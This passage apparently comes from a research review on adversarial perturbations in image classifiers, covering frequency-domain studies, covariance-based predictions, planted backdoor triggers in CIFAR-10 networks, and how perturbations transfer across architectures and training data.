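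*Intriguing Frequency Interpretation of Adversarial Robustness for CNNs and ViTs* (2025) has a related problem. On CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, the gap in accuracy between clean and perturbed images grew as a filter was widened to include higher frequencies. But a wider filter also lets through more of the perturbation, so one would expect the gap to grow almost regardless of which frequencies the perturbation is concentrated in.

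### Turning the spectrum upside down

In *On the Sensitivity of Adversarial Robustness to Input Data Distributions*, Ding, Lui and colleagues (2019) altered MNIST and CIFAR-10 without changing what the images mean to a person. Networks trained in the ordinary way reached comparable accuracy on each version, but adversarially trained networks differed significantly in robustness. This shows that the data affect how vulnerable a network is, but it doesn't show which patterns fool the network.

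Ortiz-Jiménez, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2020), in *Hold me tight! Influence of discriminative features on deep network boundaries*, searched for the shortest L2 perturbation that changes a network's answer while using only a chosen band of DCT frequencies. The length of that perturbation is the network's margin in that band, and a smaller margin means the network is more vulnerable there. On MNIST and ImageNet, the margins were small at low frequencies and large at high ones. On CIFAR-10, they were fairly even across frequencies. For a given dataset, the trend was similar across the convolutional architectures they tried.

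They then reversed the order of the DCT coefficients in every image, which swapped coarse structure and fine detail, and trained new networks on the results. The margins on MNIST and ImageNet also reversed, although not exactly. The CIFAR-10 margins were too even across frequencies for a reversal to show clearly. They also measured the perturbations for adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks. Throughout training, the perturbations' energy lay in low frequencies for networks trained on the original images and in high frequencies for those trained on the reversed images.

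The reversal is a stronger test for some architectures than for others. Mathematically, it multiplies every image by a matrix $Q$ that preserves all lengths and angles. The first layer of a fully connected network then satisfies

$$Wx = (WQ^\top)(Qx).$$

If the starting weights $W$ come from a normal distribution, $WQ^\top$ is an equally likely start, where $Q$ is the matrix that reverses an image. Gradient descent on the original images from $W$ and on the reversed images from $WQ^\top$ keeps the two sets of weights related by $Q^\top$ at every step. A fully connected network trained on reversed images therefore has exactly reversed L2 perturbations, apart from the effect of the seed, and no experiment is needed to show this. The formula $\Sigma^{-1}\mu$ also reverses exactly.

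A convolutional network treats neighbouring pixels specially, but if this architecture fixed the frequencies of the perturbations, they would not have changed. The experiment does not favour a dataset-only derivation over a training-free one, since both predict the reversal. The architecture also had an effect, as ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet fell from 76.2% to 68.1% after the reversal, although part of the loss may come from a shorter training run.

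### Removing fine detail

Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues also removed the high frequencies from CIFAR-10 by keeping only a 16-by-16 square of the 32-by-32 DCT coefficients. A DenseNet-121 trained on the filtered images developed large margins at high frequencies. It still classified 89.7% of the original test images correctly, compared with 93.0% after ordinary training. A network already trained on the original images also developed large high-frequency margins after a few more epochs on the filtered ones.

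The change was reversible. The researchers trained a network on a mixture of images with only low frequencies and images with only high frequencies. After another 30 epochs on the low-frequency images alone, its accuracy on the high-frequency images had fallen from 57% to 10%, and its margins at high frequencies had grown. When the researchers added the high-frequency images back, the accuracy recovered to 59% and the margins shrank again.

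These results are evidence against leftover starting weights being the main cause of fine-grained perturbations in such networks. If the mechanism of Melamed and colleagues dominated, a network trained on the filtered images would be fragile at high frequencies, where those images contain nothing, but the network had large margins there. But Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues trained with a weight penalty, which shrinks unused weights, so a network trained without one might behave differently.

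Accuracy on the filtered images also depended on the architecture. After ordinary training on the same original images, VGG-19 classified 61.4% of the filtered test images correctly, ResNet-18 47.0% and DenseNet-121 27.5%. The three networks therefore relied to very different degrees on the fine detail in the training images.

### A small change that switches the pattern

A synthetic dataset in the same paper shows how hard it can be to predict which of two signals a network will use. Each point has 100 coordinates. The first is $\varepsilon$ for one class and $-\varepsilon$ for the other. The second is a multiple of 20 for one class and halfway between neighboring multiples for the other, so the classes alternate in stripes. The other 98 are noise. Either a straight cut on the first coordinate or a zigzag rule on the second separates the classes.

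Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues trained fully connected networks with ten hidden layers on versions of the dataset with different $\varepsilon$. When $\varepsilon$ was below 0.2, the networks used the stripes and made almost no use of the first coordinate. Above 0.5, they switched abruptly to the first coordinate. Every network classified all test points correctly, and changing the seed did not affect the result.

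Neither of the simplest formulas predicts the switch. The class means differ by 10 along the stripes and by only $2\varepsilon$ along the first coordinate, so near the switch the class-mean difference points almost entirely along the stripes, which is the wrong direction for networks above 0.5. The inverse covariance gives overwhelming weight to the first coordinate, because the points of a class do not vary along it, and this is wrong below 0.2. The pattern is reproducible across seeds, so the data and training rule determine it, but a derivation would have to model which of the two signals the network learns to use.

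### Correlations within the perturbations

The inverse-covariance formula also predicts how pixels in a perturbation relate to each other. In *Adversarially Robust Training through Structured Gradient Regularization*, Roth, Nowozin and colleagues (2018) trained a convolutional network with nine hidden layers on CIFAR-10 and perturbed every test image with PGD, FGSM and DeepFool. They compared the covariance of the perturbations with that of the training images. The correlation between pixels disappeared within a short distance in the perturbations, while even distant pixels in the training images varied together. PGD and FGSM gave almost identical covariances.

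Roth and colleagues conclude that a vulnerable network gives too much weight to short-range patterns and too little to long-range ones. The inverse covariance would give short-range patterns even in the most accurate classifier. Consider a row of pixels in which neighbours have a correlation of 0.95 and the correlation at distance $k$ is $0.95^k$. Pixels ten apart still have a correlation of 0.60. The inverse of this covariance matrix is zero for every pair of pixels that are not neighbours. If each perturbation is $\Sigma^{-1}(x-\mu)$, the direction that makes an image less probable under a Gaussian class, the covariance of the perturbations is

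$$\Sigma^{-1}\,\Sigma\,\Sigma^{-1} = \Sigma^{-1}.$$

Their correlations would therefore vanish beyond immediate neighbours, in line with the rapid decay that Roth and colleagues measured.

The sign of the correlation fits less well. In the example, neighbouring pixels of the perturbation have a correlation of −0.50, so the pattern tends to alternate between light and dark. Roth and colleagues modelled artificial noise on the measured PGD covariance, using a function that is positive at every distance. They also gave different colour channels a positive correlation, whereas inverting the covariance of channels that rise and fall together tends to make their correlation negative. If their function has the same sign as the measured covariance, the formula predicts the range of the correlations but not their sign.

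Small convolutional filters could also produce short-range correlations on any dataset, so the comparison on CIFAR-10 alone cannot separate the two explanations. Measuring the same covariance on images with a reversed spectrum could separate them. If the inverse covariance explains the patterns, perturbations on these images would be smooth with long-range correlations, whereas correlations caused by the filters should remain short-range.

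### Planting a known pattern

Zhao, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *What Do Deep Nets Learn?*, look for a single pattern per class that makes a network predict that class on any image. Their search starts from a fixed image $x_c$, called the canvas, and learns a mask $m$ that determines which of its pixels to paste over other images $x_n$:

$$\tilde{x} = m * x_c + (1-m) * x_n.$$

The search raises the probability of the target class while penalising the size of the mask, then keeps only a fixed share of the pixels. On ordinary ResNet-50 networks, patterns covering 5% of the image had about 60% of the predictive power of real images of the class. Unlike faint perturbations, these patterns are visible patches that replace pixels, with no limit on how much each pixel changes. On ImageNet, different canvases also gave different patterns for the same class.

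The more informative test used BadNets, which plants a trigger in the training data, like the attacks that Khaddaj and colleagues studied. Zhao and colleagues trained ResNet-50 on a version of CIFAR-10 poisoned this way and searched for patterns covering 1% of the image. When the training images were not randomly shifted, cropped or flipped, the search recovered patterns very close to the planted trigger. Random shifts and crops changed the recovered pattern's shape and position. Patterns of the same size had almost no effect on a network trained on clean images. The recovered trigger must have come from the dataset, since the poisoned data were the deliberate difference between the networks.

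Ortiz-Jimenez, de Jorge and colleagues (2022), in *Catastrophic overfitting can be induced with discriminative non-robust features*, planted patterns as faint as ordinary perturbations. They gave each CIFAR-10 class its own coarse pattern of plus and minus signs $v(y)$ and added it to every image of the class:

$$\tilde{x} = x + \beta\, v(y), \qquad \beta = 8/255.$$

After ordinary training, a network was almost perfect on images with the planted patterns and no better than chance on the original test images. When the researchers gave the images in each class another class's pattern, accuracy fell to nearly zero. This swap is therefore a perturbation that fools the network, and anyone can write it down without training the network. It changes each pixel value by at most 16/255.

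This is the clearest success for a dataset-only derivation, but PGD might still find a shorter perturbation with a different pattern. The training method also mattered. Adversarial training with PGD at a budget of 6/255 produced a network that used both the planted patterns and the photographs. Adversarial training with FGSM did the same at first, but around the eighth epoch the network lost all its robustness and from then on relied on the planted patterns alone.

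Ordinary attacks seem to find planted features. *Progressive Backdoor Erasing via connecting Backdoor and Adversarial Attacks* (2022) reports that untargeted perturbations of a poisoned network, for which the attacker chooses no class, tend to push images into the trigger's target class. The perturbed images also activate features in the network similar to those activated by images with the trigger. Because this similarity is in the network's features, the perturbation need not look like the trigger pixel by pixel.

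### How far planted features resemble natural ones

A planted feature is much simpler than most structure in photographs. It looks the same in every image that contains it, usually stays in one place and predicts the label almost perfectly. A cat's fur changes position and appearance from image to image, and other animals have fur too. Recovering a trigger therefore shows that training can turn a regularity in the dataset into an adversarial pattern, but not that known statistics determine the patterns of networks trained on ordinary photographs. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues planted their features because they thought identifying the robust and non-robust features of a real dataset would amount to solving adversarial robustness.

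More realistic planted features could narrow the gap. A researcher could vary the feature's position between images, make it agree with the label only 60% of the time, or encode it in the covariance while keeping the class means equal. None of the planting experiments described here included these variations.

None of these studies kept the photographs and changed only the labels, for example by sorting the CIFAR-10 images by background instead of object. This would change the class means but not the covariance of the whole dataset, so the formula $\Sigma^{-1}\mu$ would predict a specific new pattern. None of the studies compared the perturbations for networks trained on real photographs with those for networks trained on the artificial images of Belrose and colleagues, which match only the mean and covariance of each class. Xiong and colleagues note that most work on data and robustness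 varies one property at a time and tests only on images, although properties such as dimension and class separation are hard to change independently.

The studies of natural images compared frequencies, margins or covariances before and after a change to the dataset. None computed the expected pattern from the altered dataset and then measured its cosine similarity with the perturbations of a retrained network.

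## Why perturbations transfer across models and training sets

If the training images determined the pattern, every network trained on them would share it, and a perturbation made on one network would fool the others. Perturbations often do fool networks that the attacker never used, and this transfer is the best-known argument that the patterns come from the dataset. How strong this argument is depends on what the two networks have in common and on which mistake the second network makes.

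### Kinds of transfer

| The second network has | What the two networks still share | What could explain transfer |
|---|---|---|
| Another seed | Images, architecture, learning rule | Any of the three |
| Another architecture | Images and usually the learning rule | The images, the learning rule, or properties common to both architectures |
| A disjoint training set from the same source | Architecture, learning rule and the general statistics of the images | Anything except accidents of particular images |
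| Another dataset or task | At most the architecture, the learning rule and properties of images in general | Anything except the classes |

Testing a perturbation on a model whose training set shares no images with the original is the best way to tell whether its pattern depends on particular images, as the noise fitted by Tanay and Griffin's support vector machine does. Transfer to a model trained from another seed only rules out leftover starting weights as the cause. The pattern could still come from the images, the architecture or the learning rule.

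Transfer is easiest to achieve when any wrong answer counts, and drawn circles can cause wrong answers without a dataset. If the second network makes the same mistake as the first, the perturbation is more likely to have changed something that both networks associate with the wrong class. The test is hardest when the attacker chooses the wrong class in advance, because random guessing among 1,000 classes would match that choice only 0.1% of the time.

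### A common linear classifier

In *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), Szegedy and colleagues split the MNIST training digits into two halves and trained networks on each. Perturbations made for one network also fooled a network trained on the other half more often than random noise of the same size did, although they lost much of their effect.

A year later, Goodfellow and colleagues suggested that perturbations transfer because neural networks all resemble a linear classifier trained on the same data. Linear classifiers trained on different samples from one source have similar weights, so networks that resemble them would share adversarial perturbations.

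To test this, they attacked a deep network trained on MNIST and gave the perturbed digits to two simpler models, a linear classifier and a radial basis function network. The second is strongly nonlinear because its neurons respond only to images near learned reference points. On digits that the deep network got wrong, the linear classifier chose the same wrong class 54.6% of the time and the nonlinear model 16.0%. Much of that gap arose because the nonlinear model made fewer mistakes. On digits that both the deep network and the simpler model got wrong, the figures were 84.6% and 54.3%.

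The result fits the proposal, but some agreement would arise even if the proposal were wrong. A classifier that misclassifies a 4 will often label it a 9, whatever its weights, because the two digits have similar shapes.

### Theorems about shared directions

For linear classifiers, a shared direction provably exists. Charles, Rosenberg and Papailiopoulos (2018), in *A Geometric Perspective on the Transferability of Adversarial Directions*, start with a training set that some linear classifier separates perfectly. The margin of a classifier is the distance from its boundary to the nearest training image. Let $w^*$ be the weights with the largest possible margin, $\gamma^*$, scaled to length 1. They are a sum of training images, $w^* = \sum_i \alpha_i y_i x_i$, with $\alpha_i \ge 0$ and $\sum_i \alpha_i y_i = 0$. For any other classifier that separates the images, with weights $w$ of length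 1, bias $b$ and margin $\gamma$,

$$w^\top w^* = \sum_i \alpha_i\, y_i\,(w^\top x_i + b) \;\ge\; \gamma \sum_i \alpha_i = \frac{\gamma}{\gamma^*} > 0.$$

The bias cancels because the terms $\alpha_i y_i$ sum to zero. Moving an image along $w^*$ in the direction opposite its label therefore lowers the score for its correct class in every such classifier, and a large enough step changes the prediction.

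A step along $w^*$ can be much longer than the shortest step that reaches the boundary. A classifier with a twentieth of the largest margin can have weights up to 87 degrees away from $w^*$. Its nearest training image is $0.05\,\gamma^*$ from the boundary, but reaching the boundary along $w^*$ can take a step of length $\gamma^*$, 20 times as long. The class-mean attacks of Tramèr and colleagues have the same weakness. The shortest perturbation, along the classifier's own weights, may not transfer. Charles and colleagues show an example in which the best direction against one classifier has no effect on another.

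They extend the result to two linear classifiers trained on independent samples of $n$ images. Suppose that each classifier gives a correct answer, with a score of at least 1, on a share $1-\rho$ of its own images, that no weight vector is longer than $B$, and that no image is longer than $R$. With high probability, one direction is then adversarial for both classifiers on at least

$$(1-2\rho)\,n - 2BR\sqrt{n} - 4\sqrt{n \ln n}$$

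images from each sample. With $n = 10{,}000$, $\rho = 0.05$ and $BR = 10$, this guarantees about 5,800 images. With $BR = 40$, the expression is negative and guarantees nothing.

Their theorem for two-layer ReLU networks assumes that no output weight is negative. The set of inputs that such a network classifies as negative is then convex, meaning that it contains the straight line between any two of its points. As a result, moving any input in this set in the direction from any negative training image to any positive one eventually changes its classification. This holds for every such network that fits both training images. Again, the theorem does not limit the length of the step, so the change could be large enough to visibly turn one class into the other.

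Experiments by Charles and colleagues count against the proposal that networks mostly resemble a common linear classifier. They trained 50 small neural networks and 50 support vector machines, each on 10,000 random MNIST digits. Perturbations transferred within each group, and those made on the networks fooled the support vector machines much more often than random noise did. But perturbations made on the support vector machines fooled the networks only slightly more often than noise did. If the networks mostly resembled the linear classifier, perturbations made on it should have fooled them.

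Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier*, prove that shared perturbations exist without restricting the classifiers' form. They assume that a smooth generator $g$ produces every image from $d$ random numbers $z$, each drawn from a normal distribution. Smooth means that a change of length $t$ in $z$ changes the image by at most $\omega(t)$. Two classifiers disagree on at most a share $\delta$ of images, and for each class, the share of images that the first classifier assigns to it, plus $\delta$, is at most one half. Then a single perturbation of length at most $\eta$ changes both classifiers' answers with probability at least

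$$1 - \sqrt{\tfrac{\pi}{2}}\; e^{-\omega^{-1}(\eta)^2/2} - 2\delta.$$

The proof takes an image that both classifiers label, say, "frog". By assumption, at least half of all images are ones that neither classifier labels "frog". In a normal distribution with many dimensions, almost every point lies close to any set that contains half of the probability, so a small change in $z$ produces an image that neither classifier labels "frog".

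If $\omega(t) = t$ and $\delta = 0.05$, a perturbation of length 2 works with probability at least 0.73. Fawzi and colleagues compare this length with that of a typical image, which is about $\sqrt d$ on the same scale. The perturbation is about 6% as long as the image with 1,000 random numbers, but 63% as long with 10. Salvatore and colleagues estimated that natural images of one CIFAR-10 class vary in only about 10 to 20 dimensions.

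The shared perturbation in the proof also turns the input into another image that the generator could have produced. Both classifiers' new labels may be correct, and a person might also change their label. The theorem explains why shared perturbations exist but does not show that an attack on one classifier finds them or that they look like noise.

### The argument from shared features

Ilyas and colleagues explain transfer without assuming that networks are nearly linear. Their argument needs three premises:

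1. Networks trained on samples from the same distribution learn similar non-robust features.
2. An attack on one network works by changing those features.
3. The second network uses them in a similar enough way for the change to alter its answer.

Each premise can fail separately. The first fails when two accurate networks rely on different signals in the same images, and the second fails for Nakkiran's bugs.

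To test the argument, Ilyas and colleagues used the fixed-target training set they had built by attacking a ResNet-50. They trained five architectures on it and measured how well each classified ordinary photographs. They also trained the same architectures on ordinary images and measured how often the ResNet-50's perturbations fooled them. The architectures that classified photographs better after training on the fixed-target set were also easier to fool. The same relation held when they counted only cases in which the fooled network gave the class the attacker had chosen.

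This is good evidence that transfer and learnable class information go together. Architecture also plays a large role, because all five architectures learned from the same images but differed in how much they picked up. With only five points, the relation could reflect how closely each architecture resembles a ResNet-50. That would leave a weaker form of the argument, in which the images supply the features and the architecture influences which ones a network uses.

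### How little ordinary networks share

Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, compared over a hundred attacks designed to transfer between models. They made most of the perturbations on an ordinary ResNet-50, with an L-infinity budget of 16/255, and counted any wrong answer as a success. A repeated gradient attack like PGD fooled the ResNet-50 on 99.6% of images. The same perturbations fooled VGG-16, another convolutional network, on 36.5%, and two transformers, Swin and ViT, on 15.7% and 7.5%.

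The weaker one-step attack, FGSM, transferred better. It fooled the ResNet-50 on only 49.2% of images, but VGG-16 on 54.6% and ViT on 11.9%. The extra steps of the stronger attack evidently fit the perturbation to peculiarities of the attacked network. Correcting each step of an attack with the average gradient over nearby images improved transfer instead, raising the success rate on ViT from 14.5% to 31.9%. Both results are consistent with a perturbation that has a shared part and a larger part specific to one network.

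Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, argue that a budget of 16/255 can overstate how much networks share, because a large perturbation may simply damage the image. They used only images that every network classified correctly before perturbation, and added tests with a smaller budget and with chosen classes. The table shows the average rate at which perturbations made on an ordinary ResNet-50 fooled three other ordinary ImageNet networks. OPS is an attack designed to transfer, and it changes the image in various ways before computing gradients.

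| Attack on ResNet-50 | Any error, 16/255 | Any error, 4/255 | Chosen class, 16/255 | Chosen class, 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 6.2% | 2.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| OPS | 71.9% | 14.3% | 11.7% | 0.3% |

The three other networks were ConvNeXt-B, ViT-B and Swin-B, which differ considerably from a ResNet-50, so the low PGD figures are weak evidence about transfer between seeds. In Nakkiran's CIFAR-10 experiment, ordinary PGD perturbations made a network trained from another seed predict the chosen class about half the time, although this is easier with ten classes than with 1,000.

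The OPS row shows that ordinary networks do share class-specific structure. The attack used only the ResNet-50, yet other architectures predicted the chosen class at more than 100 times the chance rate. PGD therefore misses shared directions that a different attack on the same network can find.

Wang, Zheng and colleagues also compared the networks' input gradients directly on 100 images. They replaced the gradient at each pixel value with its sign, $+1$ or $-1$, or with 0 if it was very small, and computed the cosine similarity between the resulting maps. For pairs of ordinary networks, the similarity was near zero.

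A near-zero similarity can still exceed chance. ImageNet networks usually take 150,528 pixel values as input, and two random patterns of that size typically have a cosine of about 0.003. A cosine of 0.02 would be several times the chance level but still too small for a plain attack to exploit. At a budget of 4/255, a perturbation that uses the full budget has an L2 length of about 6.1. If the second network's boundary were 0.3 away along its gradient, and the network were linear that far out, the perturbation would need a cosine of about 0.05 with that gradient to succeed. Real networks curve over such distances, so this is only a rough guide to how low the similarity between two ordinary networks must be for PGD to fail.

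### Why adversarially trained networks share more

Wang, Zheng and colleagues found consistently positive similarity among the maps of four adversarially trained networks with different architectures. These networks respond mostly to the object in the photograph, but its location alone would not explain the similarity, because maps that marked the same pixels with unrelated signs would have a similarity of about zero. The maps must also match in which pixels they brighten and which they darken. Some of that match may come from the photograph rather than the class, as with the reversed outlines in Menn and colleagues' work.

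At 4/255, PGD perturbations made on one adversarially trained network fooled another on 5.8% of images, but direct attacks on these networks succeeded on only 14% to 42% of images. Averaged over the twelve pairs of networks, transferred attacks succeeded about 18% as often as direct ones. For ordinary networks, this ratio would be about 3% if direct attacks on them almost always succeed.

Perturbations rarely transferred between two models with the same architecture but different training methods. Those made on an ordinary ResNet-50 fooled an adversarially trained ResNet-50 on 0.4% of images, and those made on the adversarially trained model fooled the ordinary one on 5.6%.

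Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025), in *Defense That Attacks*, found a similar asymmetry with other networks. They attacked four small architectures and tested the perturbations on eight larger ones, using ordinary and adversarially trained versions of each. Their attack averages gradients over 20 brightness levels between a black image and the photograph and accumulates them across steps. The table gives accuracy on 2,000 ImageNet images after perturbations of 16/255, so lower figures mean more transfer.

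| Network attacked | Accuracy of ordinary networks | Accuracy of adversarially trained networks |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 32.9% | 48.1% |
| Adversarially trained | 26.6% | 13.2% |

General damage to the images may explain part of these losses, because the budget was large and any error counted. But general damage cannot easily explain the right-hand column, where the same networks lost 35 points more accuracy to perturbations with the same budget but a different source. The advantage of an adversarially trained source was only about 6 points against ordinary networks, though it can be much larger with plain PGD. Wang, Zheng and colleagues found that perturbations made on an adversarially trained Swin-B at 16/255 fooled four ordinary networks on 78.5% of images, compared with 6.2% for those made on an ordinary ResNet-50.

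These results fit the feature view. Adversarial training leaves fewer signals for each network to use, so the signals used by two such networks overlap more. Ordinary networks also use some of the remaining signals, so they are vulnerable to large changes in those signals. Perturbations made on ordinary networks mostly change fragile signals, which adversarially trained networks do not use.

### Shared backbones, pretraining and data

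Few of these comparisons vary the training images. Mamede, Neto and Sequeira (2026) did so in *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?*, using detectors that classify a picture of a face as authentic or manipulated. With two classes, a detector can misclassify a picture in only one way, so causing any error, the same error or a chosen error is the same thing. They trained 60 detectors, one for each combination of six backbone architectures, two pretraining tasks (classifying ImageNet photographs or recognising faces) and five sets of training images. Four of the sets each contained one type of manipulation, such as face swapping, and the fifth contained all four.

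Every detector was attacked with AutoAttack and CW-EOT at a budget of 8/255, and the resulting perturbations were tested on all the others. CW-EOT looks for a perturbation that still works when the image is slightly rotated, shifted, rescaled or made noisier. Both methods fooled the attacked detector almost every time. On the other detectors, AutoAttack succeeded on 7.2% of images and CW-EOT on 19.5%.

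The table shows how many percentage points higher the success rate was when two detectors shared a property, after matching the pairs on the other relevant properties.

| Shared property | AutoAttack | CW-EOT |
|---|---|---|
| Same backbone | 22.3 | 13.5 |
| Same pretraining | 9.4 | 21.3 |
| Same training images | 3.2 | 19.0 |
| Same family (convolutional or transformer) | 3.7 | 7.1 |

The attack thus partly determines whether transfer seems to come from the architecture or from the data. A perturbation that survives small changes to the image probably depends less on the exact layout of one network's filters, and so would depend more on structure learned from images. Mamede and colleagues suggest that the two attacks exploit different similarities between detectors, but this is a conjecture because they did not measure gradients.

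The effect of pretraining on transfer makes it harder to derive perturbation patterns from the training set. Identical starting weights could explain this effect when two detectors have the same backbone, but about 86% of the matched comparisons for pretraining involve different backbones. For those pairs, the pretraining images are the more likely cause. Statistics computed only from the manipulated and authentic faces would leave out that contribution.

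Mamede and colleagues also measured how often at least one perturbation fooled a detector after they excluded source detectors that had the same backbone or were trained on all of its manipulated training images. The average was 64.5%, but this overstates how much any two detectors share because each image gets many attempts. For a detector trained on one type of manipulation, the exclusions leave 30 sources and two attacks, or 60 perturbations per image. If each worked independently on only 1.7% of images, at least one would work on about 64%. They trained each detector only once, so their results can't separate the effect of the random seed from other effects.

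### Triggers that work on unseen architectures

In *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022), Tao, Wang and colleagues studied whether triggers, fixed changes that work on many images, transfer between eight CIFAR-10 networks that nobody had tampered with. Using 100 images, they built triggers that worked on VGG-13, ResNet-18 and GoogLeNet together, then tested them on the other five networks. Some triggers were small patches, and others changed the image's style through a network's internal features, much as a photographic filter does. For each kind, one trigger aimed to make the networks classify every image as class 3 (cat in the standard CIFAR-10 order), and another aimed to do this only for images of class 5 (dog).

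Most of the triggers succeeded on more than 70% of images on the unseen architectures. The filter-like trigger for all images succeeded on only about half of images on ResNet-34, DenseNet-169 and Inception-v3. Tao and colleagues conclude that the dataset is an important cause of such triggers, and they suspect that networks learn the same misleading low-level features from it.

The success rates are far higher than those of plain attacks on a single network, partly because each trigger has to work on three networks at once, which favours features the networks share. A patch can also change its pixels by any amount, so the result is weak evidence about faint perturbations. "Cat" may be an easy target, since Menn and colleagues found that some CIFAR-10 networks classify random noise as a cat. The 10% that Tao and colleagues use as the chance level may therefore be too low for the triggers meant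 to work on all images. All eight networks learned from CIFAR-10, so the experiment cannot show whether the triggers would fail on networks trained on other images.

### Whether weak transfer refutes a dataset origin

Weak transfer between ordinary networks refutes the strongest claim, that the images and labels alone fix one pattern for every network. But each network's pattern could still consist of signals from the dataset. For example, suppose a dataset contains 20,000 independent faint signals, and each class mean lies 0.05 standard deviations from the midpoint along each of them. A network that adds up 1,000 of them, as in Goh's ensemble, classifies about 94% of images correctly. If two networks each use a random 1,000, they share about 50, and the cosine between their weights is about 0.05. A perturbation just large enough to reach one network's boundary would therefore move an image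 only about a twentieth of the typical distance to the other's.

In this example, both patterns come entirely from the dataset, yet they barely transfer. The class-mean difference contains all 20,000 signals and has a cosine of about 0.22 with each network's weights. Someone who knew only the dataset could therefore compute the average pattern over many networks, but not which signals a given network uses. If adversarial training left only 2,000 usable signals, the weights of two networks that each used 1,000 of them would have a cosine of about 0.5. Similarly, the gradients of adversarially trained networks are more alike than those of ordinary networks.

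Model-specific perturbations would also transfer poorly between two networks, so a low transfer rate alone cannot distinguish the two cases. A high rate does not prove that perturbations come from the dataset either, because perturbations that exploit common architectural weaknesses also transfer. In Stevinson and colleagues' synthetic data, transfer between seeds ranged from 5% to 98% depending on correlations in the data, so even networks of the same design can vary greatly in what they share.

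Training a new network on the perturbations separates the cases better. In the example, a new network could learn the classes from perturbations that hardly fool an existing one, because a network can learn a signal it has not used before. A new network would learn nothing from model-specific bugs, but new networks did learn the true classes from ordinary PGD perturbations, so at least part of what those perturbations contain comes from the dataset.

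The architecture comparison of Ilyas and colleagues suggests that which signals a network learns is not purely random. If it were, an architecture that was hard to fool could still learn well from the ResNet-50's perturbations. Instead, the architectures that were harder to fool also learned less from them. This suggests that architectures differ in which signals they can easily learn. A formula that includes the architecture could in principle predict such a difference, but it could not predict any choice that depends on the seed.
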